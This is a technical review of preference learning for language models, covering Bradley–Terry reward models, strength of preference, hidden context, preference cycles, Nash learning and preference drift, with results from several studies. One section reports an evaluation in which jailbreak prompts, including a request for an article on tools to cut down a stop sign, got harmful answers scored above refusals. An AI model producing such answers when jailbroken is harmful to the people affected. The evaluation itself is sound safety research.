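Annotators make errors, and their inconsistency is useful under the Bradley–Terry model, because the more consistently people choose one answer over another, the wider the fitted gap between their rewards. The reward model could then recover strength of preference without anyone asking annotators for it. Zhao and colleagues accept that earlier work proved RLHF optimal in settings like this.

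In the example of the careful and direct strategies, the frequencies could be enough. Suppose annotators choose a correct answer over a wrong one 95% of the time, and the direct answer over the careful one 60% of the time when both are correct. Those rates correspond to gaps of 2.9 and 0.4, so the careful strategy loses 0.4 points on 80% of problems, gains 2.9 on the other 20% and comes out ahead. It stays ahead as long as annotators choose the direct answer less than about 68% of the time when both are correct. If they chose it 78% of the time in that case, as the simulated annotator did on MATH, the direct strategy would come out ahead.

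This approach works only if several conditions hold. One is that the formula must fit the choices. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives the exact requirement, which is essentially that odds must multiply, as they did when two choice rates of 73% implied a third of 88%. When they don't, training finds the scores whose predictions come closest on average, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data, so the scores depend partly on which pairs the developer happened to collect.

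The data also have to be sufficient to estimate the frequencies. A reward model can pool similar comparisons across prompts, so Whitfill and Slocum overstate the problem when they object that real datasets usually contain one comparison per pair of answers, which is too few to estimate a frequency. However, Saravanan, Salla and Kota point out in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that a split can come from lasting disagreement, passing randomness or ties that a forced choice hides, and these have different implications for strength.

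The hardest condition to meet is that how often people choose an answer has to reflect how much the improvement matters. Whitfill and Slocum compare an answer that fixes an obvious spelling error with one that replaces dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would choose the better answer in both cases, so the formula gives both improvements a similar, very large gap. The less important improvement can even get the larger gap. If a third of annotators overlook a wrong dose, the correct answer wins 67% of the time and gets a gap of 0.7, while the spelling correction gets 3 or more. Frequencies measure how easily people can tell which answer is better, which depends only partly on how much the difference matters.

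Theorem 3.4 of Zhao and colleagues shows that even a perfect fit would not be enough to measure strength of preference. They keep the Bradley–Terry model but suppose that people choose an answer with probability u(a) / (u(a) + u(b)), where u is its utility. This is the usual formula with the score equal to the logarithm of the utility, so the link between score and value changes but the choices look the same. If one prompt has answers with utilities of 1 and 0.05, and another has answers with utilities of 0.01 and 0.0005, people choose the better answer 95% of the time on both. The fitted gap is also 3 on both, but the improvement on the first is worth a hundred times as much. With this link, the worst-case loss grows at least in proportion to the number of strategies, because some prompts can matter more than others without any effect on the choices.

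The usual link function may be the right one, but no number of comparisons could confirm it, so support for that assumption has to come from another source.

### Asking annotators for an amount

Whitfill and Slocum measured strength of preference directly by asking five annotators how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other. They did this for over 25,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare language models. One annotator gave a high value of 6.34 for replacing a spreadsheet error code with an explanation of common data structures. Replacing a chatty explanation of the phrase "nuclear family" with a more formal and informative one was valued at 0.13. Annotators reported that stating an amount added roughly 6% to 10% to the time per item.

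The researchers chose money because, unlike a five-point rating, it has a scale with a clear meaning. An improvement worth $5 should justify giving up five improvements worth $1. They trained a model so that the gap between its scores matched the stated amount, in a variant of DPO they call cardinal DPO. They prove that this method always finds the best available model if the data are complete and the amounts measure true value. Annotators did not have to pay the amounts they named, so they lost nothing by answering carelessly. The researchers also divided each annotator's amounts by that person's standard deviation, so that someone who considers most differences trivial counts as much as someone who considers most of them large.

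They present two pieces of evidence that the Bradley–Terry model misses strength, but neither is conclusive. The amounts have a sharper peak and thinner tails than a logistic distribution, which they think contradicts the model. But the model assumes a logistic distribution only for the random error in each judgement, not for the quality gaps across different pairs. They also found that cardinal DPO predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than ordinary DPO. This shows the amounts contain a learnable signal, but a model trained on amounts has an advantage at predicting them, and squared error also penalises scores that are correct but in different units.

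Their tests of the trained models are more useful. The most direct one used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that annotators could say which whole model they preferred. Cardinal DPO put more weight on the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, and ordinary DPO did so in 83.3%. The two methods picked different models in only 48 cases, where cardinal DPO was right 91.7% of the time and ordinary DPO 33.3% (these add up to more than 100% because either choice counts as right when the annotator is indifferent). In the remaining cases, about seven out of eight, taking the size of the preference into account did not change which model was chosen.

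In a simulation, an existing reward model supplied the true scores, and cardinal DPO achieved 50% higher average reward than ordinary DPO. The labels in this test were exact, so the result is closer to an upper limit than to what human amounts would deliver. With the human amounts, the gains were small:

| Measure | Ordinary DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the preferred answer, all pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
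| Same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as rated by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

As the theory predicts, results are better where more is at stake and worse on style. But both methods are close to chance on most rows, so neither model learned much from the data. Whitfill and Slocum accurately describe the Arena-Hard result as almost 55% more wins, but this amounts to only two more wins per hundred comparisons.

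### Graded scales

Developers more often ask annotators to choose from labels such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how earlier projects used these labels. When training Llama 2, Meta tried subtracting a margin from the gap between the two answers' scores, so that an answer marked "significantly better" had to lead by 3 more points than one marked "negligibly better". For HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset, researchers multiplied the loss by 3, 2 or 1, depending on how strong the preference was. Gunter and colleagues turned each label into a target probability, for instance 95% for the strongest and 65% for the weakest, which correspond to score gaps of 2.9 and 0.6.

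In all three methods, a person picks the numbers. Afsharrad and colleagues instead assume that an annotator's impression is the score gap plus random error, and that the annotator gives the label whose interval contains that impression. Training learns the boundaries between intervals together with the scores, so nobody has to decide in advance how far apart "slightly better" and "better" should be.

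They trained reward models this way on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, which have seven grades. On 448 held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, their model predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. For comparison, they fitted grade boundaries to reward models already trained with the three older methods. The best of these reached 16.1% and 48.7%. Random guessing would get the exact grade 14.3% of the time, so the best older model was barely above chance on that measure and the other two were below it. The older models surely captured more about strength of preference than these scores suggest. The boundaries fitted afterwards may have been poor, which would make the new method look better by comparison than it is.

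Results on choosing the better answer are more mixed. Across two standard benchmarks and three base models, the new method beat the best of the three older ones in 7 of 12 set-ups. In a comparison with an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model that ignored the grades, the new method made 282 errors and the ordinary model made 433. That comparison used one base model and one dataset, the same pairing that gave the new method its highest score on that benchmark.

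Afsharrad and colleagues also shifted the grades in the training data by one level, and accuracy on the benchmark hardly changed even when they shifted every label. They consider this a strength, because the learned boundaries absorb the shift. It also suggests that these benchmarks can't measure whether the reward model has learned strength of preference correctly, since they only test whether it puts the better answer first. The researchers did not train a language model with their scores, so the experiments don't show whether grades lead to better trade-offs between prompts.

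The labels may not mean the same thing across prompts, because annotators could judge each prompt on its own scale. Someone might call one poem "significantly better" than another and use the same label when comparing a safe dose with a dangerous one. The method would treat both gaps as equal. Grades can still help identify which choices are likely to be stable. In the three-day repeat test, people repeated strong preferences more often than slight ones, though the sample was small. The time an annotator takes to decide may also help.

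### Scores and written criteria

Numerical scores show strength of preference directly, but people use the scale differently. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect by having 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each of three categories. They rated every painting from 1 to 5 on qualities such as composition and brush technique, and also compared pairs of paintings on the same qualities. The experts' rankings agreed more closely when they came from comparisons than from ratings (0.795 against 0.697 on Kendall's W, where 1 means identical rankings), and comparisons did better in 14 of 15 combinations of category and quality. The experts made about twelve times as many comparisons as ratings, but the advantage remained when the researchers equalised the numbers.

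The comparisons alone did not determine a scale. Two standard ways of converting them into scores gave results that differed by an average of 0.28 points on the five-point scale. When the researchers tied the scores to a few paintings whose ratings the experts closely agreed on, the difference fell to 0.16. They therefore use comparisons to order the paintings and a small number of ratings to set the scale.

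This fits a result that Zhao, Dai and Awasthi take from voting theory. If a learner can also ask for a few cardinal judgements, the worst-case loss stays below a fixed factor however many strategies there are. The number of these judgements grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies, and they could be as simple as flagging especially bad answers. The paintings support combining comparisons with a few such judgements, but they are easier to rate than a general assistant's work. Experts in one tradition share an idea of what a 4 means, whereas a 4 for a poem may have nothing in common with a 4 for tax advice.

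Developers can also account for strength of preference in the instructions they give annotators, most simply by telling them to declare a tie unless one answer is significantly better. In the three-prompt example, A and C would then tie on the first two prompts, where they differ by 0.1, and C would win the third. C and B would tie on the third, and C would win the other two, so C would rank first overall. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi expect this to work only for a narrow set of tasks, where a coarse idea of success is enough. On other tasks, many small differences recorded as ties could add up to an important one.

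A fuller version is a rubric, a written list of criteria with points that a person or a model uses to score each answer. A rubric could take off ten points for a wrong dose and one for a spelling mistake, which sets the trade-off once for all prompts, so the algorithm doesn't have to infer it from which answers win comparisons. The points are only as good as the judgement of whoever writes the rubric.

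The backtracking test gives some indication of how much written instructions can change an annotator's choices. The longer instructions defined helpful, truthful and correct answers and said that correctness usually comes first. They raised the share of pairs in which the simulated annotator chose the backtracking answer from 6% to 22% on MATH and from 30% to 41% on LiveBench. The annotator still preferred direct answers on both sets, perhaps partly because the same instructions discouraged long or rambling answers. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi suggest explicitly telling annotators to reward checking, or at least not to penalise it when it turns out to be unnecessary. They consider this a stopgap because the developer must know in advance which habits lead to good results, which training is supposed to find out.

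## Context, disagreement and cycles in a single reward score

A preference dataset pools the choices of many people, who judge for different purposes and sometimes under different instructions. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a person's choice but is not an input to the reward model. Examples include the annotator's identity, the criterion they had in mind, the day of the week and momentary errors. Almost every preference dataset therefore contains some hidden context. The reward model gives each answer one score, so training has to combine choices made in different contexts.

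### How a minority loses the vote

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a Bradley–Terry reward model also combines different people's choices by Borda count, which ranks answers by their average probability of beating the alternatives. When the scores fit the data as well as possible, each answer's predicted wins add up to its actual wins, so an answer with a higher average win rate needs a higher score. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs, and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

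Their example is an assistant that helps students apply to college. The company asks its customers which answers are more helpful. Most customers come from wealthier families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that a paragraph about the grant is worth 10 points to each of 20 customers, because it tells them how to afford college, and minus half a point to each of the other 80, because it takes up space. The paragraph adds 160 points in total, yet the answer without it wins 80% of comparisons.

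The Bradley–Terry formula turns that 80% into a lead of 1.4 points. With a weak KL penalty (β = 0.1) and a reference model that writes both answers equally often, the trained model mentions the grant about once in a million answers. More comparisons from the same customers would not help, because 80% is the correct figure. The score gives the large benefit to 20 people no more weight than a slight annoyance to any other 20.

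With more than two answers, the ranking also depends on which alternatives the developer included. Suppose 60 annotators rank essay advice first, grant information second and a list of links last, while 40 rank grant information first, the links second and essay advice last. Essay advice beats each of the others 60% of the time. Grant information beats essay advice only 40% of the time but always beats the links, so its average win rate is 70% and it gets the highest score. If the developer leaves out the links, essay advice comes first.

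Annotators can exploit this. If the 60 people falsely report that they prefer the links over the grant information, the grant information's average falls to 40% and essay advice wins. Voting researchers have long known that Borda count rewards this kind of misreporting.

If hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, as passing moods might, the reward model still ranks answers by their average value to people. Hidden context distorts the ranking when it matters much more for some answers than for others, as with the grant. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that no method can always recover average value from comparisons alone, and that average value isn't necessarily the better guide, since it would let a small group with extreme preferences dominate.

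### Giving each answer a range of scores

Their remedy, distributional preference learning, is to train a reward model that outputs a range of possible scores for each answer. In one version the model outputs a mean and a spread, and the predicted chance that a person prefers a to b is

P(a preferred to b) = Φ((mean(a) − mean(b)) / √(spread(a)² + spread(b)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both spreads are 0.5, the formula predicts that people choose a 92% of the time. With spreads of 2, it predicts 64%. The model can therefore fit a nearly even split either with two similar means or with wide spreads. In the other version, the model gives a probability to each of several fixed score levels.

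The researchers tested both versions on Anthropic's data, in which half of the comparisons record which answer is more helpful and honest and half record which is less harmful. They trained reward models on the mixture without marking which instruction applied to each comparison. Then they used jailbreaks, prompts designed to draw a harmful answer from a model, and checked whether each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe refusal. They also tried a cautious score, taken from the bottom 1% of each answer's range.

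| Comparisons and score | Harmful answer scored higher | More helpful answer scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, ordinary score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only, ordinary score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, ordinary score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, mean and spread, average score | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Both, mean and spread, cautious score | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Both, score levels, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
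| Both, score levels, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

One prompt asked for an encyclopedia article about the tools for cutting down a stop sign. The ordinary reward model scored the article above a refusal. The new model also gave the article a higher mean score, but with a wider spread, because annotators judging helpfulness and annotators judging harm would disagree about it. Because of that spread, the refusal had the higher cautious score.

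The improvement comes from scoring cautiously, since both new models did worse than the ordinary one when the researchers used the average score. The best result still has more than three times as many failures as the reward model trained on harmlessness alone, though that model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. The researchers scored existing answers and did not train a chatbot, so the table doesn't show how often these prompts would work on a finished model.

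The spreads can also be used to estimate how much hidden context a dataset contains. In the version with means and spreads, the answers' text accounted for 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data, 77% on the harmlessness data and 53% on the mixture. The version with score levels gave 63%, 53% and 41%, so the figures are useful for comparing datasets but are not reliable as absolute measurements. A wide spread can also come from one annotator's inconsistency. The method also draws the two answers' scores independently, although the same person, with the same tastes, judges both.

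### Preferences that go in a circle

Three people with consistent preferences can make choices that no single score fits. Suppose the first ranks three answers A, B, C, the second ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. To match these majorities, a reward model would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts a 50–50 split on every pair, but the true split is 67–33. Social choice theorists, who study how to combine individual preferences, call this pattern of majorities a Condorcet cycle.

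Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that a reward model can represent the majority's preferences if and only if they contain no such cycle. A cycle makes this impossible because of the contradiction above. Without cycles, the majority choices put the answers in a single order, and any scores that decrease from the most preferred answer to the least will represent those choices.

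They also estimate how likely cycles are. If three people rank three answers at random, the chance of a cycle is 1 in 18. But language models can write a huge number of answers to a prompt, and as that number grows, the chance of at least one cycle among them approaches 1 exponentially fast. The proof covers at least three annotators whose rankings follow the Luce model. In that model, each person builds a ranking by drawing one answer after another, with better answers more likely to come early.

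This result is weaker evidence about real reward models than it sounds. It guarantees only one cycle, which could involve three nearly equal answers whose order hardly matters. The model also treats annotators' rankings as independent once the answers' quality is accounted for, whereas real disagreement comes from shared tastes and values, which could make cycles more or less common.

### Differences that annotators overlook

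A reward model can also get the order wrong when there is no cycle. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) assumes that annotators have limited attention, so an obvious difference between two answers affects their choices more than an equally important one that takes effort to find. In the paper's model of annotators, the log-odds of a choice equal the difference in value times an attention multiplier, plus a default tendency such as a liking for familiar formats. The multiplier can differ for every pair.

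Suppose three answers, A, B and C, are ranked from best to worst. A's advantages are hard to see, so annotators choose it over B and over C only 60% of the time. C has a glaring fault that B lacks, so they choose B over C 88% of the time. The majority is right about every pair, but the Bradley–Terry model puts B first because B's average win rate is 64% and A's is 60%, as the Borda result implies. Some scores would put A first, but training does not find them because it also fits how often people choose each answer. The model could match all three rates only if the odds of choosing A over C equaled the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C, the condition that Pukdee and colleagues identified.

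An even split can mean either that two answers are equally good or that annotators missed an important difference. Xing shows that comparisons alone cannot distinguish these cases, regardless of the method or the number of comparisons. With the right defaults, any assignment of values to answers can produce the same choice rates. This matters most for safety when answers are fluent but subtly misleading, because the difference is large and hard to notice.

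Recording how long people take to choose may give some of the missing information. Xing reanalysed 31,854 choices by 25 people, who judged which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. Average response time fell from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest differences, and response time carried far more information about the size of the difference than the choice did. But the angles were in plain view, so we can't tell from these data whether response time would reveal a flaw that the annotator never noticed.

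### Scores made of several numbers

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, replace the single score with a vector, or list of numbers. In the simplest form of their General Preference Model, each answer gets two numbers, x and y, which one can picture as an arrow on a clock face. The log-odds that people prefer answer i to answer j are

s(i, j) = x(i) × y(j) − y(i) × x(j)

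This is the product of the two arrows' lengths and the sine of the angle from i to j. Answer i beats any answer whose arrow lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from its own, so three answers whose arrows are a third of a turn apart form a cycle. If every answer has the same y, the formula reduces to a difference between two x values, which is the Bradley–Terry model. The model treats a longer vector as several two-dimensional arrows and adds up their results with weights that depend on the prompt.

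A network that takes both answers as input can also represent cycles, but it must run once for each pair, or 45 times for ten answers. The General Preference Model runs only ten times, once for each answer.

Zhang and colleagues built four test sets with cyclic preferences. In one, honesty beat truthfulness, truthfulness beat helpfulness and helpfulness beat honesty. Their model predicted every choice correctly, while Bradley–Terry models predicted between 50% and 63% of them. Because the researchers created the cycles themselves, the results show that the model can represent cycles, but they don't show how often cycles occur in people's choices.

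RewardBench is a standard test of whether a reward model ranks the better of two answers first. Using a vector instead of a single reward raised the average score from 74.9% to 82.3% with a 2-billion-parameter base model, and from 90.6% to 91.9% with an 8-billion-parameter one. RewardBench has only one pair of answers per prompt, which cannot form a cycle, so the gains probably come from the vector's extra flexibility.

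The researchers then trained language models against both kinds of reward model and had GPT-4 Turbo compare the models' answers with its own. Training against the General Preference Model gave a higher win rate in all 12 comparisons, but it also produced longer answers, which language-model judges tend to favour. Once the benchmark corrected for length, the Bradley–Terry version had the higher win rate in 10 of the 12. In one of these, the General Preference Model's win rate was 48.3% against 44.2% for Bradley–Terry before the correction, and 37.7% against 42.2% after it.

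Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, point out a weakness in the vector score. An answer can be better than three others that form a cycle among themselves, but on a single clock face the model can't represent this. The best answer's arrow would need all three others within the same half turn, and arrows within one half turn cannot form a cycle. Longer vectors solve this case, but for any fixed length there is some cycle that leaves no room for a best answer. Huang and colleagues therefore add an ordinary score to the vector part:

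s(i, j) = r(i) − r(j) + cyclic part(i, j)

With a large enough r, the best answer ranks first regardless of the cycle. On RewardBench 2, a harder test in which the model usually has to pick the best of four answers, the hybrid scored 57.6% with the smaller base model, compared with 56.4% for the General Preference Model and 55.9% for Bradley–Terry. With the larger base model, the hybrid scored 71.0% and the other two each scored 70.1%.

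These gains are about as large as the biggest effects of minor design choices, since removing a single part of the hybrid changed its average by 0.1 to 1.1 points. A version with longer vectors and one of the hybrid's constraints removed scored 71.3%, above the best complete model. The researchers also cite the hybrid's lead on questions with several equally good answers as support for their approach, but with the larger base model that lead was 74.5% to 73.5%, which one extra correct answer in 102 would produce.

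### Training when no answer is best

When preferences form a cycle, there is no top answer to train the language model toward. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed Nash learning from human feedback for this case. It treats training as a game in which two models answer the same prompt and the one whose answer people would prefer wins. The solution is a model that no other model beats more than half the time on average. In the three-way cycle, this model gives each answer a third of the time.

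Developers often approximate this by self-play. The model writes several answers to a prompt, the preference model estimates how often each would beat the others, and training makes the frequent winners more likely. A single round is much like Borda count, but the next round compares answers from the updated model, so the set of alternatives changes. In the college example, grant information led only because it always beat the links. Once the model stops writing the links, grant information loses that advantage and essay advice wins. This is not clearly an improvement, because 40 of the 100 annotators ranked essay advice last and none ranked grant information below second.

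Liu and colleagues prove that a model trained to this equilibrium varies its answers only if no single answer beats every other by majority. They present this as a way to preserve minority preferences, since under the Luce model an answer that beats all others becomes rare as the number of answers grows. When such an answer exists, the model never gives the one the minority prefers. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give the simplest case in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, where slightly more than half of annotators prefer one of two answers. Both Nash learning and RLHF without a KL penalty then give that answer every time. With a KL penalty of β = 1 and an evenly split reference model, ordinary RLHF would give the two answers in close to even proportions.

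Kim and colleagues want a model to give each group's favourite answer in rough proportion to the size of the group. Comparisons alone aren't enough to do this exactly. If half the annotators rank three answers A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly. The same happens if half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B, yet A is a favourite only in the first population and B only in the second. Their algorithm works out which group sizes fit the comparisons and chooses a model that guarantees every group at least some fraction of its share. Developers could estimate the group sizes with much less guesswork if they recorded which choices came from the same person.

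Huang and colleagues trained language models by self-play with their hybrid score, and the final models won 46.8% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts. Models trained by self-play with a Bradley–Terry model won 40.9%, and those trained with the General Preference Model won 42.1%. But the gain may come more from a stronger ordinary score than from the cycles. By the formula for their training schedule, the cyclic part has no weight in the first round, 29% of its full weight in the second and 42% in the third and final round, while the ordinary score gets extra weight throughout.

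### How common cycles are in real votes

Xing also looked for cycles in votes from Chatbot Arena. Removing ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 32 language models. About 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds was cyclic, meaning that no set of scores could reproduce it. Random noise alone would produce 2.5% on average and would reach 4.2% less than 1% of the time. The excess is probably real but small, and it weakens when ties count as half a win for each side.

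The best single score loses 0.0034 bits per vote (one bit is the information in a fair coin toss), or about 0.0013 bits after a rough correction for noise. A single score would lose 0.082 bits per comparison on the cycle among three annotators, at least 24 times as much.

These votes are used to rank language models across many prompts and people. A strong cycle among the answers to one prompt could cancel out in the totals, and a cycle among models could arise just because different pairs of models received different kinds of prompts. Reward models score individual answers, so to measure the cycles that matter for them, researchers would have to ask many people to compare the same answers to the same prompt.

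If the cyclic part is small, the choice of training method should matter little. Koriyama and Liang (2026) prove in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* that Nash learning then gives nearly the same model as RLHF with a suitable score, and that the difference shrinks in proportion to the cyclic part. But their measure of the cyclic part depends on the worst pair of answers, so a small average on Chatbot Arena does not guarantee a small difference on every prompt. Still, the theory fits the gains of about one percentage point on RewardBench 2.

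Hidden context has a larger measured effect. Mixing helpfulness and harmlessness judgements cut the variation that the text explained from 77% or more to 53%, and the resulting reward model scored a quarter of the jailbroken answers above the safe ones. Anthropic's annotators were explicitly told to judge by different criteria, so the effect may be smaller in other datasets. Developers can often deal with hidden context by recording it, which also removes many cycles. Each of the three annotators in the cycle has an ordinary ranking, so a reward model that is given the annotator's identity can fit all three with plain scores. A cyclic model reproduces the group's win rates without describing any one person's preferences. But recording the annotator leaves fewer comparisons to learn each person's preferences from, and it can't help with differences that nobody noticed.

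### One person in two situations

Even when an assistant knows whose preference it is, that preference may hold for one request and not apply to the next. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests whether assistants notice this. Each of its 1,227 test pairs combines one stored preference and one request with two situations, one in which the preference should guide the answer and one in which the assistant should set it aside. The 45 preferences cover topics such as food, films and daily routines, and the situations vary in who is present, how much time or money is available, or whom the recommendation is for. In every case the assistant also receives 15 other memories about the user.

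In one example, the stored preference is to drink only hand-poured, single-origin coffee, and the user wants advice on what to order at a market counter. The user has plenty of credit in one version and only enough for the self-serve urn in the other.

The researchers tested eight models from eight developers in two ways. In one test the model chose among four prepared replies, and in the other it wrote its own. A model succeeded on a pair of situations only if it handled both correctly.

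| Model | Chose correctly in both | Wrote correctly in both | Used the preference in both written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 9.3% | 88.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 59.5% | 10.6% | 83.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.4% | 5.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 17.9% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 18.3% | 75.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.2% | 13.5% | 81.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 54.1% | 12.7% | 81.2% |
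| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 3.6% | 92.0% |

Random choices would succeed on 12.5% of pairs in the first test, so most models clearly took the situation into account. When the researchers removed the situation, the models they retested no longer chose differently between the two versions. But when writing freely, all eight models usually followed the preference in both situations, even on pairs where the same model had chosen correctly. A stricter instruction to set aside preferences that don't fit raised GPT-6 Astra's success in writing from 17.9% to 26.8%, but the model still used the preference in both answers 54% of the time.

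This failure differs from the ones in reward models because here the assistant has the context. The tests use finished assistants with a memory, so they don't show whether preference training causes the failure. They do suggest that adding context to the data won't be enough if the model still treats a preference as a rule.

The low scores for written answers may overstate the problem. Another language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, judged the answers, and GPT-5.5 wrote the situations. Two people who checked a separate sample of 200 revised pairs agreed almost perfectly about when the preference applied, but they did not check the scoring of the written answers. The scores also exclude 6% to 18% of pairs, depending on the model, mostly because an answer offered both options without choosing or an output was unusable.

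Some failures are also open to dispute. When the user could afford only the urn coffee, Claude Opus 5 advised skipping it and buying coffee at another shop later. The benchmark counts this as a failure because the user asked what to order at that counter. Someone who drinks only hand-poured coffee might well agree with it.

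## Preferences that drift between data collection and use

Preferences can also become outdated. Developers collect comparisons over months, and people then use the finished model for months more. The voting site Chatbot Arena, for example, gathered about 240,000 votes from over 90,000 users between April 2023 and January 2024, according to *Chatbot Arena* (2024). Over such a period, events can make a good answer wrong, tastes in writing can change, and a site first used by enthusiasts can attract a different public. Researchers call it preference drift when such changes leave older comparisons out of line with what people currently prefer. These causes lie outside the assistant, but using assistants can also change people's preferences.

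### Why drift looks like noise

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Right Now, Wrong Then* that ordinary preference training treats drift as label noise. Suppose a developer collects the same number of comparisons each week for 100 weeks. For the first 80 weeks, people choose a long, cautious answer over a short one 80% of the time. Their tastes then change, and for the last 20 weeks they choose it only 20% of the time. Over the whole dataset, the long answer wins 68% of comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry model gives it a lead of 0.75 points. A population that had always mildly preferred long answers would produce the same overall win rate. But people now prefer the short answer by 1.4 points, so the trained model will favour the answer most of them reject. Unlike random errors, which would only shrink the gap between the two scores, drift can reverse their order.

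### Giving recent comparisons more weight

Son and colleagues add a time index to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(a preferred to b at time t) = sigmoid(r(x, a, t) − r(x, b, t))

Each answer can now have a different score at each time step, which could be a day or a week. Estimating a separate score for every step would take far too much data, so their method, non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO), estimates only the current one. It uses older comparisons as weaker evidence about the present. If the current step is T, a comparison from step t adds this to the loss:

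−γ^(T − t − 1) × log sigmoid(β × log(π(w) / π_ref(w)) − β × log(π(l) / π_ref(l)))

This is the DPO loss multiplied by a weight. The discount γ lies between 0 and 1, and the latest comparisons, from step T − 1, have a weight of 1. As γ approaches 1, all the weights approach 1 and the method becomes ordinary DPO. When γ is close to 0, only the latest step counts.

With 100 time steps, 100 comparisons per step and γ = 0.95, a comparison loses half its weight in about 13.5 steps, and those from the first step have a weight of only 0.006. The weights of all 10,000 comparisons add up to about 2,000. Because the weights are uneven, the estimate is about as noisy as one from 3,900 equally weighted comparisons. If preferences had not changed, the random error would be 1.6 times as large as with ordinary DPO.

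In return, the new preferences count for much more after a sudden change:

| Step at which preferences change | Share of comparisons made after the change | Share of total weight after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50% | 93% |
| 66 | 35% | 84% |
| 81 | 20% | 65% |

In the example of the long and short answers, preferences changed after 80 of 100 weeks. With these weights, the long answer's share of wins falls from 68% to 41%, and the short answer ranks first. Its lead is 0.35 points, a quarter of the true 1.4, because the old comparisons still have 35% of the weight. A lower γ would bring the estimate closer to the current preference but base it on fewer comparisons.

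### Tests on simulated drift

Son and colleagues tested the method on datasets they created, so they knew when preferences changed and by how much. They trained Llama-2-7b-chat, a 2023 model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, and measured how often its implicit DPO score was higher for the currently preferred answer in new pairs. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

One set of tests used GlobalOpinionQA, which contains survey questions and the share of people in each country who chose each answer. The first third of the training period used American opinion, the last third used opinion in Germany, Japan or Brazil, and the middle third blended the two. The researchers kept only answers on which the two countries differed by at least 20 percentage points. NS-DPO ranked more than 60% of the new pairs correctly, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO.

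They also added the time step to each prompt in ordinary DPO, but this made no meaningful difference. This may be because the model has to learn how preferences depend on a number in the prompt and then apply that relationship to step 101, which never appeared in training.

Another test used prompts and answers from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. One existing reward model chose the preferred answers up to the change point, and a different one chose them afterward. The researchers also varied the share of pairs on which the two reward models disagreed, from 50% to 100%. When the models disagreed on most pairs and the change came late, NS-DPO's lead over ordinary DPO reached 20 percentage points. When the models disagreed on 70% of pairs or fewer, the two methods performed about equally well. In a third dataset, the standard for judging answers switched from helpfulness to safety,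 and NS-DPO led by more than 10 points even when the switch was gradual.

NS-DPO also matched ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback when there was no drift. The researchers conclude that it is safe to use when a developer doesn't know whether preferences have changed. But this test had only 500 pairs, so it could have missed a difference of a few points. A developer with less training data would also lose more by discounting part of it.

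Choosing γ may also be harder in practice. In the helpfulness and safety tests, the researchers calculated γ from the step at which they had made preferences change, which a developer would not know. A small simulation without a language model is more encouraging, because accuracy stayed above 80% for any γ from 0.5 to 0.97.

The main limitation is that all the drift was simulated, using the difference between American and Japanese survey answers to represent change over time and a switch between reward models to represent a change of taste. The largest gains came when preferences reversed on about 90% of pairs, which is unlikely to happen in a real population from one week to the next. More recent research still relies on simulation. *PEARL* (2026) inverts the rewards of simulated users so that 75% of them change their preferences over three rounds of training, after which preferences stay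 fixed. It excludes endless drift as unrealistic, on the grounds that preferences settle after a transition. *PREFER* (2026) simulates a reader of product reviews whose interest moves steadily from one aspect of the product to another. Its method updates an estimate of the reader's interests after each interaction, but the estimate lags behind the change.

### The price in theory

Son and colleagues also prove a limit on how much worse the trained model can be than the best available one, measured by average reward under current preferences. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is

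d × √B × n^(−1/4)

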